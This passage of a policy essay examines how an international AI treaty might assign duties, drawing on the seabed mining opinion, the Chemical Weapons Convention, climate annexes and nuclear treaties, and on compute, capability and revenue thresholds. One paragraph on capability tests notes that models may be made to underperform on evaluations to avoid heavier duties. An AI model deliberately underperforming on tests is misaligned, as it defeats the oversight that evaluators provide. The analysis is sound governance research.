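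AI developers could avoid a duty by building a data centre in an exempt state, which takes time, power and a supply of chips, or by renting computing power already there. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large networks of interacting AI agents, calls for agreements that leave no safe havens for agents that pursue harmful goals. Even states under the same law may compete by enforcing it differently. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of this inside the European Union, where national authorities run "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under supervision. A company may pick the sandbox it expects to be least strict.

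Companies also have an interest in exaggerating the risk that they will leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", or moving to wherever the rules are weakest, would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. The article treats such warnings as part of an industry case for fewer rules. But if the warning is accurate, it supports common rules at least as well as weak ones.

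### What the Seabed Chamber decided

International judges considered almost exactly this problem in a 2011 case about seabed mining. A private company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority approves its plans. In 2008 Nauru and Tonga each put forward a sponsored company. Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an annual output of $34 million, according to the American Society of International Law. Its government had assumed that it could limit its liability if something went wrong. It later asked to defer its application and proposed that the Authority seek a legal opinion, arguing that developing countries could not otherwise take part.

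The Authority sent its question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). It was the Chamber's first case, according to the United Nations' *Law of the Sea Bulletin, No. 75*. Seven of the eleven judges came from developing countries, and no judge wrote a separate opinion.

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) holds that a sponsoring state must make its best efforts to ensure that the company it sponsors obeys the rules, by passing suitable laws and enforcing them. Lawyers call this due diligence, or an obligation of conduct. The state does not guarantee the result, so it is not liable for damage merely because its company caused it. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, so mining requires more care than searching for minerals.

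The judges then held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to all sponsors, including developing states. The convention has many provisions that favour developing states, but none lightens these duties. The judges also reasoned that if poorer sponsoring states had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in those states, acquire the local nationality and avoid stricter controls. They warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the marine environment and the uniform application of the highest standards of protection. The phrase recalls the "flags of convenience" under which shipowners register vessels in states with lax rules.

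The judges did allow the treaty's rules to vary some of the duties a sponsor has besides supervising its company. One is to take precautions against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. The mining regulations borrow this duty from the Rio Declaration, under which states take precautions "according to their capabilities", so it may be stricter for developed states. How strict it is depends on a state's scientific and technical ability in the relevant field, not simply on its wealth. The judges refused to extend this flexibility to the duty to follow best environmental practices.

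The main advantage for developing states is in access. The system reserves half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing states, and the convention provides for training and technology transfer. The judges thus kept the duty to supervise the same for all states and pointed to assistance as the way for poorer states to take part.

An AI treaty could treat a state that hosts a foreign company's data centre like a sponsor. The state would owe the same supervision as any other host, but an inspector in a small ministry would not have to anticipate dangers that only a specialist could foresee. The Chamber did not fully resolve a weakness in this approach, which is that a company looking for light treatment might choose a host because its officials know little. The equal duty to follow best practices limits the problem, and in AI an international team of evaluators could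 limit it further by doing the work that the host's officials cannot. Such limits matter more in AI because a seabed miner needs an international contract before it starts and an AI developer does not.

### A narrow core and wide discretion

In July 2026, the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva organisation that works on technology and security, published a proposal that divides AI rules into three layers. Its founder, Stauffacher (2026), argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that governments get into difficulty by trying to coordinate on AI as a whole. He takes his model from banking. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left most other regulation to each country.

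The first layer is a binding core for risks that cross borders and could be catastrophic. Stauffacher names two such risks, losing control of the most capable systems and the use of AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. The core would cover a system if its training compute passed a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and its capability was well beyond the previous state of the art. That range is 10 to 100 times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals.

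The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation. States and developers would share methods for testing models, use common formats for incident reports and model documentation, and recognise one another's safety assessments. Stauffacher expects them to cooperate because incompatible systems are expensive. In the third layer, governments would keep full discretion over everything else, including deployment, online content, data, procurement and industrial policy. He thinks most states will refuse the binding core unless the same bargain gives them access to AI.

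The core would apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models, which fits the weakest-link argument and makes it easier for rivals to negotiate. The threshold is less convincing. At the lower end of the range, an average giant data centre could complete a qualifying run in about two weeks, so compute alone would no longer pick out only the very top of the frontier, which is Stauffacher's aim. The capability test would have to do that, but nobody can demonstrate a model's capability before training it. A test based on advances over the previous state of the art would also miss a developer that reproduced last year's most dangerous model, even though, for a weakest-link risk, the second developer to reach a dangerous capability matters as much as the first.

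Incident reporting does not fit neatly into a voluntary layer either. States can adopt a common reporting form voluntarily, but the SARS episode is a good reason to make the report itself compulsory. Stauffacher seems to agree. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a speech prepared for a conference in Shenzhen that August, he wanted developers and deployers of advanced systems to have a duty to report serious incidents. National discretion over deployment also needs a limit, because a government that lets a company publish the weights of a model covered by the core makes an irreversible decision for every other country.

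### Common, variable and optional duties

The table uses these arguments to classify ten possible duties as common, variable or optional. Several common duties are activity triggers, which require nothing of a state until the activity takes place there. The variable duties are differentiated obligations, and the optional ones are left to each government.

| Duty | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a specified dangerous kind of training | Common | One exempt site could cause the harm that the ban is meant to prevent |
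| Supervise permitted frontier training | Common | Developers could move to a host with lighter rules |
| Protect the weights of dangerous models, and control their publication | Common | A thief needs one copy, and nobody can recall published weights |
| Report serious incidents quickly | Common | One government's silence can leave all the others unprepared |
| File routine reports on chips and training | Variable | Most states have little to report and few people to report it |
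| Take precautions against uncertain dangers | Variable, above a common minimum | Recognising such dangers takes expertise that some states lack |
| Carry out safety research | Variable | One laboratory's success can help everyone, so the most capable states should do the work |
| Pay for inspection and assistance | Variable | Contributions add up, and poor states' shares would be small |
| Use shared testing methods and document formats | Optional | States and developers save money by matching one another |
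| Regulate ordinary uses, online content and public procurement | Optional | Most of the effects stay within the country |

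## Tying duties to compute, capability or developer size

An activity trigger only works if the treaty defines the activity exactly. Under a duty to supervise "frontier training", any government could argue that the training in its own country falls short of the frontier. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. Most AI proposals base it on training compute, though a treaty could also use a model's capabilities or its developer's size.

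### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best working example of differentiated obligations. Every party promises never to make, hold or use chemical weapons. But many of the chemicals involved also have ordinary uses. Manufacturers make plastics from phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, and inks from thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. The Convention therefore allows peaceful production and lists the riskier chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve and blister agents with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

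The official text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sets the yearly amounts at which a party must declare a plant and those at which the plant becomes open to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | Every declared facility |
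| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The same amounts apply to all 193 parties, but about half of them have nothing to declare. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that had declared relevant activities for 2024 and another 11 that had filed a form saying they had none. Only 24 had declared plans for a Schedule 1 facility in 2026. Serbia and Slovakia are among them, but Germany, which has a far larger chemical industry, is not. The parties did not have to negotiate which tier each of these countries belonged in.

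The triggers depend on the kind of chemical as well as the amount. A party must declare a plant that makes more than 1 kg of BZ, an incapacitating agent, but a phosgene plant only above 30 tonnes. For Schedule 2 chemicals, declaration starts at a tenth of the inspection level, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide to the declaration form. Inspectors therefore know about a plant well before it grows large enough to inspect.

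A Schedule 2 plant is also covered if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next one, so its owner can't avoid inspection by pausing production for a few months, and the OPCW learns of new activity before it begins. An AI treaty would need forecasts even more, because a report filed after a training run has finished is too late to stop it.

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine what parties must declare, but the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is broader. It covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount suited to that purpose. The ban therefore extends to new nerve agents that no schedule lists. For AI, this suggests banning dangerous systems in general terms and using numerical thresholds mainly to decide who has to report and accept inspections.

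### Training compute as the trigger

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft of such a treaty, would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and required governments to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP, for instance through outside audits and information security rules. It would also have banned human-level AI regardless of the compute used, so that the prohibition, like the one on chemical weapons, did not depend entirely on a numerical threshold.

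The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A party must report each run of 10^22 FLOP or more in advance, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft sets the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

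The same limits apply to every party, but only the US and China, which sit on the draft's governing council, can refuse permission. *Article IV*, a version of the same text on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to an international agency. An application is approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. A university in Kenya would probably find this easier to accept than waiting for signatures from Washington and Beijing. The agency would need enough staff to read every application in time, since any it overlooked would be approved by default.

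Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty that would leave the numerical threshold, and the method of calculating it, to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Above that threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and unlike several earlier proposals, it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

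If the treaty leaves the number out, nobody has to amend it when technology changes, but parliaments have to ratify a limit they haven't seen. Most states have no safety institute, so they would have little say in a rule that binds them. Scholefield and colleagues noted in early 2025 that China had no official institute, only five institutions that together did similar work.

Domestic laws start at much higher levels. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that level on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, starts at 10^26 FLOP, as did the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The table shows how many H100s would reach each level in 100 days, using the same method as before.

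| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Fewer than 1 | Regulation begins in Miotti's draft |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | Approval begins in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | The institute's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | Ban in both drafts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
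| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | California and New York |

The treaty drafts set lower thresholds than the laws because they are meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, while the laws mainly require leading developers to disclose and manage risks. The threshold also determines how many states would have duties in practice. Few could host a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but almost any country with a decent university computing cluster would have runs to report at 10^22 FLOP. A treaty could copy the chemical weapons rules and require a simple declaration at the lower threshold, with approval and inspection starting ten or a hundred times higher.

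The unit of compute also needs a definition. Miotti counted 32-bit operations, which use more digits than developers usually need. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. Without a rule like this, a developer could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and claim that each operation should count as half.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

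A kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not amend its lists of chemicals until 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Compute thresholds go out of date much faster. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r every year, then a capability that needs C₀ today will need

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

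after t years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses r = 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, what took 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. A developer could then match a model that California's law covers while using about a ninth of the law's threshold. After a little over four years, the requirement would be down to 10^24 FLOP, or about 290 H100s for 100 days.

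The threefold rate is an average over past models, and the true rate may now be higher, particularly as developers use AI for more of their own research. At tenfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10^24 FLOP in two years. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another such jump might eliminate a threshold's comfortable margin within months.

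Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on which models the treaty is meant to cover. The threshold has to fall as the compute requirement drops if the treaty is meant to cover all models above a certain level of danger, but it has to rise as the leading developers build larger models if the treaty is meant to cover only those few developers. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year and the largest training runs grow threefold a year, then starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and the second would be 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 81 times as high.

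The falling threshold is the right one for a risk that a single developer anywhere could cause. But each year it brings more states under the treaty's heavier duties, including some that have nobody to carry them out. A government that signed because the rules did not affect it might find a few years later that they apply to its national university.

Proposals differ on who should revise the threshold and how often. Miotti wanted a conference in Geneva at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, thought revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

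Alternatively, the parties could write the formula into the treaty, so that the threshold falls each year unless they vote to stop it. If they deadlocked, the treaty would then get stricter instead of weaker. They would still have to agree on r and would need a way to correct it if research slowed down or sped up.

The institute's draft would also ban research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI, because they make compute thresholds outdated. If the ban worked, the thresholds would last much longer. But governments would have to monitor what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers were working on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

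### Testing what a model can do

Compute only stands in for what governments actually worry about, and the institute's drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly.

With a capability trigger, evaluators would test each new model for particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or copying itself to other machines. If the result was strong enough, the state responsible for the developer would take on heavier duties, which might include securing the weights against theft, admitting foreign auditors or blocking the model's release. A capability trigger would track the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, and developers could not avoid it by using a more efficient training method.

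Capability tests give results only after the model exists, when a thief may already have copied the weights. A government can use the results to decide whether to allow a release but not whether to allow the training, which is why the institute settled for tying duties to compute.

The results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and that Britain's safety institute does not consider current tests good enough to certify a system as safe. They also describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering biology exam questions is very different from helping an amateur make a pathogen. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial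 of whether non-experts with access to the model get further than those without it. Such a trial would be a better basis for treaty duties, but it would be slower and more expensive than a set of questions.

Under a treaty with a capability trigger, both a developer and its government would benefit if the developer's model did badly on tests. Some developers also say that they can get better performance from their own models than outsiders can, because they know how to prompt them. Evaluators would therefore need enough access to find abilities that neither the developer nor its government would want to demonstrate, including permission to retrain the model for the test.

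The parties would also have to decide what happens when test results are unclear. If evaluators have to prove danger, most models with unclear results will remain under the lighter duties. The alternative, which Scholefield and colleagues attribute to Miotti and Wasil, is to make developers provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Neither evaluators nor developers can yet fully prove their case, so who bears the burden of proof could matter more than which tests are used.

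Compute and capability work better in sequence. The compute threshold identifies a run before it starts, and tests during and after the run determine what happens next. Under the institute's draft, the technical body can ask for copies of a model at intermediate stages and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes test models at intervals throughout development. The EU's law lets a company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP seek an exception from the extra duties by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities that would justify them.

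### The developer's revenue or spending

California's law has two tiers of developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish certain information about it and report serious safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares smaller companies the cost of such a plan, and a regulator can check it from existing accounts.

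New York's 2025 RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature's leaders had agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

Spending tracks the dangerous activity more closely than revenue does. A start-up with billions from investors and no product has almost no revenue, but it may be training one of the largest models in the world. A government laboratory never has any revenue. Revenue can also bring in the wrong companies, such as a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in sales. A revenue test therefore makes sense only when combined with a measure of AI activity.

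A spending threshold covers different training runs as the price of compute changes. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $70 million and fall below New York's original threshold, though it would be no less dangerous. Treaty parties would also have to account for exchange rates, companies that own their chips and pay no rent, and subsidised electricity, which a state could use to lower its developers' reported spending.

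Developer size is a better basis for adjusting paperwork and fees than for deciding who may train a dangerous model. A small company that trains above the limit poses much the same risk as a large one and probably has weaker security. If it can't afford the inspection, a treaty can fund it instead of waiving it.

### What a compute count can miss

Developers do a growing amount of training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They might have the model attempt thousands of programming problems and reinforce the approaches that succeed. A threshold that counts only pretraining misses this later training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft counts both stages and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP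 existed in mid-2025, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public, but large improvements to them would still need many chips. The treaty should also add up successive rounds of training on one model, so that a developer can't stop at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the model and call the next round a new run.

Compute used to run a model is harder to cover than compute used to train it. Some models can solve harder problems when given more time, without any change to their weights. This makes them more capable than their training compute suggests, by an amount that depends on how much compute someone pays for at the time. The institute's drafters acknowledge that controls on use would have to be more invasive than controls on training. Governments would have to monitor the everyday operation of AI services, most of which is harmless.

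Distillation is another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's 2025 bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. A treaty could likewise apply the same duties to a distilled model as to the original. This would be fairly easy to enforce when one company makes both models, but much harder when a company in another country has collected the answers through a public chat service and does not admit it.

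Small specialised models may be the most serious gap. A model that designs proteins or viruses could be dangerous at a scale where a general chatbot would be harmless. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore required reports on general models above 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets lower thresholds for more dangerous items, requiring declarations at 1 kg for BZ and 30 tonnes for phosgene.

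An AI treaty could have its own schedules, with a separate compute threshold for each class of model. It could also relax the threshold for safe classes, as the institute's draft does by letting the technical body approve larger runs for self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The lower threshold for biological models would bring in states that have strong biology laboratories but no frontier developer, and their scientists would reasonably ask for quick, confidential licensing. Deciding which class a model belongs in would also cause disputes, since a general model can learn biology from ordinary text.

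### From a company's activity to a state's duty

An AI treaty would bind states, but most of the activity it covers would take place inside companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW deals with governments, and each government uses national law to make its companies comply. In India, plants send their declarations to the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which files them with the OPCW, according to the authority's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The British authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and people who want to make or keep certain very toxic chemicals need a licence. Even in this established system, 21 of the 90 states with activities to declare for 2024 filed late.

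The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses a similar method. Each party promises not to carry out training above the limit and not to permit it by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This phrase leaves open which party is responsible for the French laboratory that trains in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, because Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, France over the laboratory and the United States over the owner of the chips.

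The host state can enter the site and cut off the power, but it may know very little about what the chips are doing. The home state can demand the company's accounts, question its directors and require it to hold a licence wherever it trains. The host state can therefore check compute more easily, while the home state can more easily check revenue or spending.

If a developer carries out 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a training run in Texas and 5 × 10^25 in the United Arab Emirates, the total is above 10^26, but neither site reaches it. The developer's home state is the obvious candidate to add the two together because it can require the company to report all its training worldwide. Still, neither state should have to rely entirely on the other. Scholefield and colleagues also want cloud companies to report how much compute their customers use, which would give the authorities a second figure to compare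 with the developer's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has precedents for giving both states involved a duty. When one party transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. If one state had a chemical weapons plant on another's territory, the host state had to arrange with the owner for a full declaration. In the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the Convention, the definition of an inspected state includes a state whose facility is on a host's territory. Article VII also requires parties to apply their criminal law to their own citizens' violations anywhere in the world. This covers only natural persons, so an AI treaty would have to mention companies explicitly to make home states control those companies' foreign operations.

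For AI, the host state could be required to identify large sites and stop unauthorised runs, while the home state would license the developer and report its total compute. Both would have to notify the treaty body of any run above the threshold, so the body could tell if one failed to report. If the home state had not joined the treaty, the host would have to refuse the run or license the developer itself.

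A state can also regulate models sold in its market, as the EU does, even if they were trained elsewhere. This gives importing countries some influence over foreign developers, but none over models that developers keep for their own use.

Governments may also train models themselves, particularly for their armed forces, which would make the state responsible for supervising itself. Miotti extends his thresholds to military systems, as do Scholefield and colleagues. A revenue test would miss a government project, and a compute threshold would catch it only if other parties had some way to see the chips.

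## Placing states in tiers by name

An activity trigger saves negotiators from classifying states, but a treaty must also determine who pays for inspectors in poorer countries, who sits on the governing council and whose ratification brings the treaty into force. None of these depends on a particular training run, so negotiators still have to pick out states, and the simplest way is to list them by name.

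The states' names usually go into an annex, which has the same legal force as the rest of the treaty. Negotiators agree on the annex together with the main text, and an article gives a duty or a right to every party on the list. A state accepts its classification when it ratifies. After that, its duties stay the same even if its economy doubles in size, unless the parties amend the list. An amendment that gives a state heavier duties normally requires that state's consent.

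Governments like the certainty of being placed in a tier by name, because a finance ministry can work out what the duties will cost before parliament votes. Naming states also means nobody has to collect statistics or argue about their accuracy. This is an advantage for AI, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has.

### Who went on the climate lists

The UN climate convention of 1992 (UNFCCC) assigns its heavier duties through two lists. Those in Annex I must limit emissions, and those in Annex II must help developing countries. According to the secretariat's page *Parties & Observers*, Annex I included the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, as well as Russia and other former communist states whose economies were in transition. Annex II leaves out the countries in transition. The European Economic Community,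 the EU's predecessor, was on both lists.

Negotiators thus borrowed the OECD's membership list instead of devising a test of wealth or emissions. This spared them a long argument, but the OECD had not chosen its members for reasons related to climate. Turkey was on both lists because it belonged to the OECD, although it was much poorer than Singapore, which was on neither. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD within four years but stayed outside Annex I. Annex I also included Czechoslovakia, which broke up in 1993, and the parties did not agree to delete its name until 1997, in the decision *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*.

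The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in December 1997, turned the general duty to limit emissions into a binding target for each listed state. Several governments wanted a new list. The EU's version included Mexico and South Korea, and both objected that joining another organisation should not affect their climate duties. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China opposed any new categories. Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, therefore kept to the convention's existing list, Annex I. The protocol's Annex B gives a percentage for each state on that list except Belarus and Turkey, which had not yet joined the convention. A typing error left Ireland and Italy out of one draft.

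Estrada had also proposed putting the targets in an "attachment" to which new countries could be added automatically. Other delegates asked what legal status it would have and feared that their commitments could be changed without their explicit consent. They replaced it with an ordinary annex, which was acceptable because it offered more certainty but was also harder to amend.

### The Senate's objection

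In 1995 the convention's parties agreed to negotiate new commitments for Annex I states only. The US Senate objected in *S. Res. 98* (1997), passed on 25 July, before the protocol was finished. The resolution listed 129 countries as outside Annex I, including China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. The Senate called the exemption of these 129 countries "environmentally flawed" and warned that developing countries' emissions could pass those of the United States and other OECD members as early as 2015.

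The resolution opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I states unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. A small, slow target for China would have met this condition, because the resolution did not demand equal cuts. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The US Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting.

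The resolution had no legal force, but 34 senators are enough to block a treaty. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 and never sent it to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* reported at the time that the administration had said it would wait for developing countries to make their own commitments. A longer list might not have brought the United States in, given the senators' worries about cost, but the short one gave opponents an argument that no senator voted against. That argument grew stronger when China became the world's largest emitter in about 2006 and still had no target under Kyoto.

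The division also affected the negotiations. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, used published daily summaries of the climate talks to examine 62,097 occasions between 1995 and 2013 when one country or coalition supported or opposed another. In a 1999 exchange, the EU suggested a way for all countries to eventually limit their emissions, and China and India answered that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer recorded this as China and India opposing the EU and agreeing with each other.

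Two countries on the same side of the Annex I line were more likely to support each other, even after Castro and Kammerer controlled for other similarities between them. Support was strongest among the countries outside Annex I, although these ranged from oil exporters to small islands and had much less in common than the OECD members did. The researchers found no sign that years of meeting as a group had brought these countries closer. They conclude that the exemption itself gave the countries a shared interest to defend, because if one accepted a target, the others would come under pressure to do the same.

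The summaries leave out most of what delegates said in private. The effect of the list is also hard to separate from that of the Group of 77, which is decades older and has nearly the same members. Still, the finding should worry anyone drafting an AI treaty. A list that exempts 190 states from a duty may lead those states, including some that will host large data centres within a few years, to form a coalition to keep the exemption. *The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) found that moving between the climate annexes was possible in principle but difficult in practice.

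### A class that closed in 1967

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no country, but it works like a list because only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then.

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, a year and a half after the cut-off, so no state could qualify by rushing to test a bomb during the talks. Using a definition instead of a list also let the negotiators classify China, which had tested a bomb, without having to say which government represented it. In 1968 Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing, and the government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations. Beijing and France did not join the treaty until 1992.

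The class is permanently closed, or nearly so. A state that tests a weapon later can join only as a non-nuclear state, which means giving the weapon up. Amending the treaty requires the agreement of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each of the five can therefore veto any change to the definition, which favours them.

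AI negotiators could use the same kind of cut-off date by defining a frontier state as one where a developer had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before 1 January 2026. The effect would depend on whether frontier states get a privilege or a burden. A closed class would stop newcomers from claiming an exclusive right to continue frontier training, but it would also exempt them from any inspections that only frontier states must accept. A state that reached the frontier in 2028 would then have some of the world's most dangerous models but only the duties of a state without any. A cut-off date therefore works for limiting a privilege, but would undermine a treaty that used it to assign heavier duties. A future date would be worse in either case, because it would give states a reason to rush to reach the threshold before the date or to stay just below it until the date had passed.

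### Forty-four names and a treaty that never started

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every party to carry out nuclear explosions, and its duties are nearly uniform. Its Annex 2 instead lists the 44 states that must all ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, a commentary on the annexes, explains how the number came about. Several nuclear-armed states insisted that the treaty should not start without all five of them and the three "threshold states" (India, Israel and Pakistan), which either had nuclear weapons or could soon build them. Other governments refused to accept a list that contained only those eight or looked arbitrary. So the negotiators worked backwards to a formula with three conditions:

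- The state was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body, on 18 June 1996. The body had agreed to add several members, including Israel, the day before.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency listed it as having a nuclear power or research reactor.
- It had formally taken part in the conference's 1996 session. This excluded Yugoslavia, whose name on the list might have implied that the other signatories recognised the government in Belgrade as the old federation's successor.

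The formula covered all eight states, along with 36 others such as Peru, Bangladesh and Norway. Each of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it. India said in 1996 that it would not sign, and objected to a clause that, without its agreement, made its ratification a condition for the treaty's entry into force.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, with nine of the 44 required ones missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of holdouts from eight to nine, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

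Even a list of only the original eight states would have blocked the treaty, because six of them are among the nine holdouts. The formula gave 36 more states a veto, and three of them, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are using it. The treaty has still had some effect. Fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades, and an international network of monitoring stations is operating. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Limits on testing still depend heavily on voluntary restraint, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

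Other treaties have done better at limiting how many states can block entry into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three named governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and any 40 others. It entered into force in 1970, 22 years before France and China joined. The Kyoto Protocol weighted ratifications by emissions. It needed 55 ratifications, including Annex I states that together had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Some delegations wanted 75%, and Estrada made sure ministers knew this would give the United States a veto. At 55% no single state could block the protocol, and it entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

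The same rule would work differently in an AI treaty because compute is more concentrated than emissions were. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, any threshold above 28% gives it a veto. At a 55% threshold, it could meet the compute condition alone. Drafters who want both the United States and China in from the start would do better to name them. Naming them would give each a veto, but a treaty missing either one would leave a large part of frontier development uncontrolled anyway. Drafters should name another state only if the treaty would be pointless without it.

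### Seats for the most advanced states

A treaty can also use a list to distribute power. A 35-member board oversees the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget and inspections. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing board fills ten seats each year with the member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced member from any of the statute's eight regions that the ten don't cover, which usually brings the total to 13. All the agency's members elect the other 22.

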